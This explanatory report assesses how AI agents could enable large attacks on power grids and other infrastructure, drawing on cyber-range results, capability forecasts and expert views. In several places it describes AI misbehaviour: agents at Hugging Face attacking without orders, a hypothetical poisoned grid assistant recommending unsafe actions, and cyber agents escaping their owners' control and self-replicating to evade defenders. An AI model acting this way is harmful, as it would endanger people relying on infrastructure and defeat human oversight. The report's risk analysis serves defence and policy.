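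Van der Merwe does not dispute that this would be dangerous, but he argues that AI able to give lower-skilled attackers this capacity would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, possibly including worms. Before Anthropic's Mythos models existed, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters, 17 to 21 at a time. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage within a year roughly tripled when respondents were asked to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful exploits that worms need.

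The expectation that worms and other dangers will come first is a good reason to add safeguards before the grid scenario becomes possible. It is less reassuring about the grid itself, because developers could respond to the earlier dangers badly or too late, and anyone can keep using an open-weight model after its developer regrets releasing it. It also assumes that the ability to run a large operation arrives after the narrower skills that make worms possible, but general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, so the interval could be short.

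### A lower threshold

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for it alone. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier" and may make better thresholds. He still considers the scenario useful for understanding the wider range of risks to infrastructure.

The estimate of $143 per person per day gives a rough idea of why the smaller attack is easier. The table assumes that costs rise in proportion to people and time. Because the first day of a blackout does less harm than the fifth, the table probably understates how large the shorter outages would have to be.

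| Damage | Outage needed | If the blackout lasts one day | Compared with Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7 million person-days | 7 million people | About 120 times |
| $10 billion | 70 million person-days | 70 million people | About 1,200 times |
| $100 billion | 700 million person-days | 700 million people | About 12,000 times |

The US grid serves about 330 million people, so even a nationwide blackout would have to last about two days to cause $100 billion in damage. A blackout that caused $10 billion in damage could be over in a day. The attacker would still have to start a very large cascade of failures, but would not have to damage many generators or keep crews from restoring power for a week. Past grid attacks have been far smaller, although the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017 without a blackout.

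The security company Centrii estimated that a coordinated attack on grid batteries in Texas could cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage and affect 30 million people, according to Batteries International. The attackers would need to control about 1,500 units, or 5.4% of the fleet. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) points out that dispersed generation and batteries increase the number of targets an attacker must hit, which should protect the grid. But if a few companies manage the batteries remotely, an attacker could need far fewer than 1,500 separate intrusions. At $143 per person per day, a loss of $12 billion means 30 million people without power for about three days, and $65 billion means about 15 days. The upper estimate therefore depends on the same long outage that makes the $100 billion scenario so hard to achieve.

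Even $10 billion may be too high a threshold for some purposes. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, Casper told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. An attack on hospitals could kill more than 50 people while causing far less than $1 billion in damage, and it would not need to involve the grid.

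A threshold also has to lead to a proportionate response. Centrii, which sells assessments of such risks, estimates that securing the Texas batteries would cost between $800 million and $2.8 billion. If its figures are right, the work would break even by preventing an attack that otherwise had a chance of between about 1% and 23% of happening during the life of the equipment.

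## Forecasts of how long each barrier will last

Decisions about paying to protect a grid battery or setting a threshold for safeguards on an AI model depend on how long the present barriers are expected to last. AI agents have tended to gain particular abilities sooner than experts forecast. Experts' forecasts of damage are harder to check because most of the forecast dates have not arrived.

### Reliability

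In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet run long attacks reliably. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published the same month, supported this with capture-the-flag experiments. Agents quickly solved easy and medium tasks, typically on the first try, but consistently failed tasks that needed long-horizon planning. After an error, they rarely fixed their work or changed their approach.

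Within five months of the February judgement, a model was taking over AISI's simulated company network in most of its attempts, and by October the Cairn agents were breaking into real companies. The judgement fairly described the evidence from 2025, but anyone who used it to plan for 2027 would have been badly misled.

AISI tracks this progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far outperformed even that trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, so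 the test could no longer measure them well. METR, a nonprofit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, estimated a doubling time of about 4.2 months in the spring and about 3.6 months in November.

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows nearly threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. On METR's newer tasks, the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability. By the end of 2027, 13 months later, that would grow to about 83 hours at the slower rate and about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, at the faster one.

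The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 prepared for more than six months, and six months of full-time work by one person is about 1,000 hours. The faster trend would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2028 and the slower one in mid-2030. This comparison is crude because the attackers were a team, they spent some of that time waiting, and METR's tasks mostly involve software that an agent can test as often as needed.

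On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least about 74% at 95% confidence. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

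Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models got through by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. In February, agents lacked this ability to recover from errors. AISI sees no evidence that progress will slow, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

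The reliability barrier has largely gone on office networks without defenders. It may last longer on control networks, where a failed experiment can stop a process or reveal the intruder. AISI's only published completions of an industrial range are still the three by Mythos Preview in May.

### Access

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, that had gone unnoticed for over a decade. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports this in its version of a Financial Times feature. By mid-November the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and says attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws.

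Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays constant, the number they exploit will rise as more flaws are published. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. If a device has 20 newly published flaws in a year, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 25%. With 40 flaws, it is about 43%.

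Most criminals do not need new flaws. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, told the Financial Times that hackers mainly use AI for phishing, and will not spend money on unknown flaws while phishing gets them in for free. He makes an exception for China, Russia and the United States, which he suspects of stockpiling their best exploits. The NCSC's figures fit his account. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, which patching does little to prevent.

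Defenders have less and less time to fix the flaws that attackers do use. In May 2025, the NCSC said in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and forecast that AI would almost certainly shorten that time by 2027. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

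Few owners of industrial equipment can patch quickly, because they have to plan outages well ahead and some old controllers have no patch available. If engineers can update a device only at its annual maintenance, a flaw that becomes public on a random day stays open for six months on average. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. A utility that does so has to send people to read and adjust the equipment, which is work that connecting it was meant to save.

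According to Antena 3, US officials blamed the rush to update software for the November outages at Microsoft and the National Security Agency. They also blamed it for the ground stop, but that explanation does not match the FAA's account.

Zero Energy is also evidence about the access barrier, since the models found routes that AISI had not planted. A misconfigured router helped them by letting them reach protected services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. This makes the result a weaker measure of the models' skill, but the error is realistic, since AISI made it despite spending five months on the network, hiring a security company to help build it, and having the NCSC review its design. A utility with a small IT staff will probably make more such errors.

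The access barrier will last longest where attackers have no network route to the equipment. A better model cannot log in to a well pump that has no outside connection, or turn the simple serial link between a Polish wind farm and its grid company into a general-purpose network connection. Where a company relies on a firewall and a password, the barrier lasts until an agent finds a mistake the company has made, and far more agents will probably be looking for such mistakes by the end of 2027.

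### Detection

The automated protection on Zero Energy's computers did not stop the models, and Zero Energy had no security staff or AI system to respond to alerts. Haigh cautioned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6 Astra had barely improved on its predecessor in Irregular's evasion tests.

Attackers also gain on defenders by finishing sooner. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. The three South Korean banks that published their detection times took about 42 hours on average to notice intruders. If the chance of detection is the same every hour, a defender with that average would notice a 42.6-hour intrusion before it ended about 64% of the time, and a 15.4-hour one about 31% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the same defender would have about a 12% chance of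 noticing an intrusion that short before it ended.

This assumes that the newer model makes no more noise per hour than the older one, and nobody has published how much noise either model made. The exercise also ended once the models controlled the research systems, but an attacker on a power grid would have to stay hidden for longer.

Defenders hope that AI will speed them up as well. The NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield" with some agents that search for weaknesses and others that respond to attacks in real time, and the British government has announced £60 million for its first phase, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that in operational technology (OT) and hospitals "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive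 as the attack itself". A defending agent that judged 1,000 events a day and wrongly cut something off in one case out of 10,000 would make such a mistake about every ten days. The mistake would annoy an employee in an office, but it could lead to the loss of a turbine at a power station.

Thapa and colleagues conclude that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, at least for now. An attacker can try anything a model produces, but a utility has to show that a defensive tool is fast enough, raises few false alarms and keeps proper logs, and it usually needs a person to approve the tool's recommendations. These requirements are sensible, but because of them defensive AI will probably reach control rooms later than offices.

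### Context knowledge

Thapa and colleagues found in an August 2026 review that AI lowers this barrier without removing it. They add that how much effort AI saves depends on the complexity of the target, the attacker's tools and skill, and how realistic the setting is.

The conclusion is plausible but rests on older evidence than its date implies, because the literature search behind it ended in January 2026. The search therefore missed the first AI completion of Cooling Tower, the attack plans in the Frenos study and the AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. All three suggest that the barrier has fallen further than the 2025 literature indicated, although none involved an AI agent causing a chosen effect at a real plant.

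Robert Lee, who runs Dragos and co-wrote *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, puts more weight on the erosion of the expertise barrier. He told the Financial Times that hacking groups can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. He also said that OT is often poorly protected because attacking it used to be so difficult. If he is right, owners have been relying on attackers lacking expertise, and their equipment becomes much easier to attack once a model supplies that expertise.

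The need for knowledge that nobody has written down is a more durable barrier. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, and its makers tested it on a physical replica of the centrifuge systems. AI models may one day replace such a replica with a simulation built from a plant's documents, but the simulation would repeat any errors in those documents.

AI may also spread site knowledge in ways that depend little on the attacker's skill. Thapa and colleagues warn about employees who paste operational data into AI tools that their company has not approved, which puts the data on outsiders' servers. They also describe a hypothetical attack on a power grid whose operators use an AI assistant to help with incidents. An adversary corrupts one of the assistant's sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator carries it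 out. The adversary would need much less knowledge of the grid than the attackers in Ukraine did, because the operator would supply the access and the assistant some of the expertise.

By the end of 2027, attackers will probably be able to get competent advice about almost any documented equipment. They will likely take longer to learn to predict how a particular site will respond, and those who can test on other people's exposed controllers will learn this first.

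### Operational capacity

The GovAI analysis found that the main obstacle to a very large grid attack is coordinating many skills against many targets. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states will build agents capable of this. They describe a system in which a planning component directs separate components for research, network access, deceptive messages and malware. In their judgment, tools available in 2025 could handle every stage of an attack almost alone except the last, in which the attacker causes the intended effect. They thought most of the remaining work was joining the parts together.

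Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim autonomous cyber agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives a government leverage over its opponents. A small country might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy cuts off its leadership. States competing to build these agents would be tempted to deploy them before testing them properly. Dubber and Lazar are most concerned about an agent that escapes its owner's control and copies itself across many networks, since defenders would have to find every copy.

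Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile, because large models can fail in unfamiliar situations and an opponent can feed them false information. They reply that networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because each packet of data carries labels identifying it. They add that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This is a good argument about spreading from computer to computer, but it is much weaker for controlling machinery, where a number in a controller's memory may carry no label. The two worms also damaged whatever they reached, which requires no understanding of the target.

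Defenders might not notice the traffic when a large model copies itself. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that companies failed to notice in time, including one from the insurer Anthem and one from AT&T in 2024. An agent could also put full copies only where it found spare computing power and leave tiny programs elsewhere. Their examples come from large office networks, and a transfer of that size would stand out on the quiet control network of a substation if anyone were watching. But an agent does not have to copy itself onto the target's network, since Cairn and ARTEX ran on attackers' own servers and sent commands from there.

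An agent run from outside depends on computing power that someone can cut off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (not Robert Lee of Dragos) makes this point in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. A traditional botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, costs little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Commercial providers can watch and stop it, and attackers who use open models have to pay for the machines themselves. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same weakness in experimental malware that contacts an AI service as it runs, and reports that models were too large to embed in the malware.

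Access to AI limits these attacks more than money does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, one attempt on each of 50 networks like Zero Energy would cost $8,400, and attackers using stolen AI keys would not pay even that. Dubber and Lazar expected an agent that could spread itself over many machines to be a few years behind the technology of 2025, because slow connections between the machines would hamper it.

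### How much time a restricted release buys

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model had become too good at finding software flaws and the company wanted time to build stronger protections, according to Antena 3. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software first. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the model had shown AI's potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

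The advantage over competitors was short-lived. In May GPT-5.5 matched the first version's score on The Last Ones. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The first published takeover by the open-weight Kimi K3 came in July, about three months after Mythos Preview's.

Three months is probably too low an estimate of the open-weight lag. Kimi K3 succeeded only once in 10 attempts, and on average it got little further than Claude Opus 4.6 had in April. One success in 10 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the lag is six months, open-weight models should match in March 2027 what GPT-6 Astra could do at its release in September 2026, including solving Zero Energy. If the lag is nine months, they should do so in June 2027. The safeguards on commercial models would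 then matter less to attackers. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some attackers already switch to open models when Claude refuses to help them.

The value of a few months depends on how much defenders can repair in that time. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, although maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

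A delay of three to nine months helps large software companies, which can fix a flaw and update millions of computers within days. It helps the owner of a turbine controller much less, because the owner must wait for the maker to write a patch and then for the yearly maintenance stop to install it. A restricted release therefore protects infrastructure mainly by allowing time to patch the office computers, firewalls and remote-access software that an intruder would have to get past.

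### Rogue swarms or human attackers

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not claim that a swarm will do this.

Amodei's reasoning starts from the break-in at Hugging Face in July, where agents attacked without orders and sacrificed themselves for the group. He acknowledges that the harm was minimal, but thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also believes that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors. He wants companies to slow down while safety research catches up, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part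 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws to require testing, outside evaluators and speed limits.

Several security specialists told Axios that the botnet scenario was implausible. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the internet consists of too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover, and Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Others were closer to Amodei's view, including Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, who argued that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to do billions of dollars of damage. Sabin notes that the agents at Hugging Face had no safety filters, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the accident Amodei fears would happen inside an AI company, where staff routinely test models without those filters.

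A blackout would also be harder to cause than this scenario, because a botnet can use any badly protected device, while a grid attack requires access to particular machines in one region. A persistent botnet could still harm infrastructure indirectly by overloading the connections that banks and small utilities depend on.

Robert Lee of Dragos considers such scenarios a distraction from the people who already use AI to attack. According to Antena 3, he thinks the situation is less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. He thinks defenders can win, but he does not expect them to.

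Figures from Orange Cyberdefense, a firm that tracks cyber extortion, support part of Lee's argument. The firm counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000, up 41% from 2025. The average rise from 2020 to 2025 was about 36% a year, so incidents were growing almost as fast before AI agents were capable. Orange found no automated attack led by AI in 2026, but its count ended in September, just as the Cairn campaign began. If extortion grows by 36% to 41% again, there will be about 14,000 incidents in 2027.

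The NCSC's forecasts are close to Lee's. It thinks Britain's infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. It also thinks AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on the country before 2028.

| Forecast | What it implies by the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
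| METR's and AISI's trends continue | Agents complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person between two and eight weeks | Doubling times lengthen through 2027 |
| Amodei | Since September at the latest, a swarm has been able to hold a botnet across the internet | Agents still cannot keep control of many defended networks in tests |
| Dubber and Lazar | States may have working prototypes, while agents that spread and sustain themselves may still be some way off | Agents still fail at the last stage of an attack |
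| Lee | People have directed the worst attacks, with AI's help, and more of the attacks have hit OT | The year's most damaging attack has no human attacker behind it |
| NCSC | Britain has had a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware and probably several AI-powered attacks on infrastructure | Neither has happened |

Some of these forecasts could come true together. If a criminal group directed a swarm on the scale Amodei describes, Lee would still be right that people were the danger. But the two forecasts imply different first steps for governments. Amodei's implies controlling how AI companies build and test their models, while Lee's implies securing the water plants and substations that attackers can already reach.
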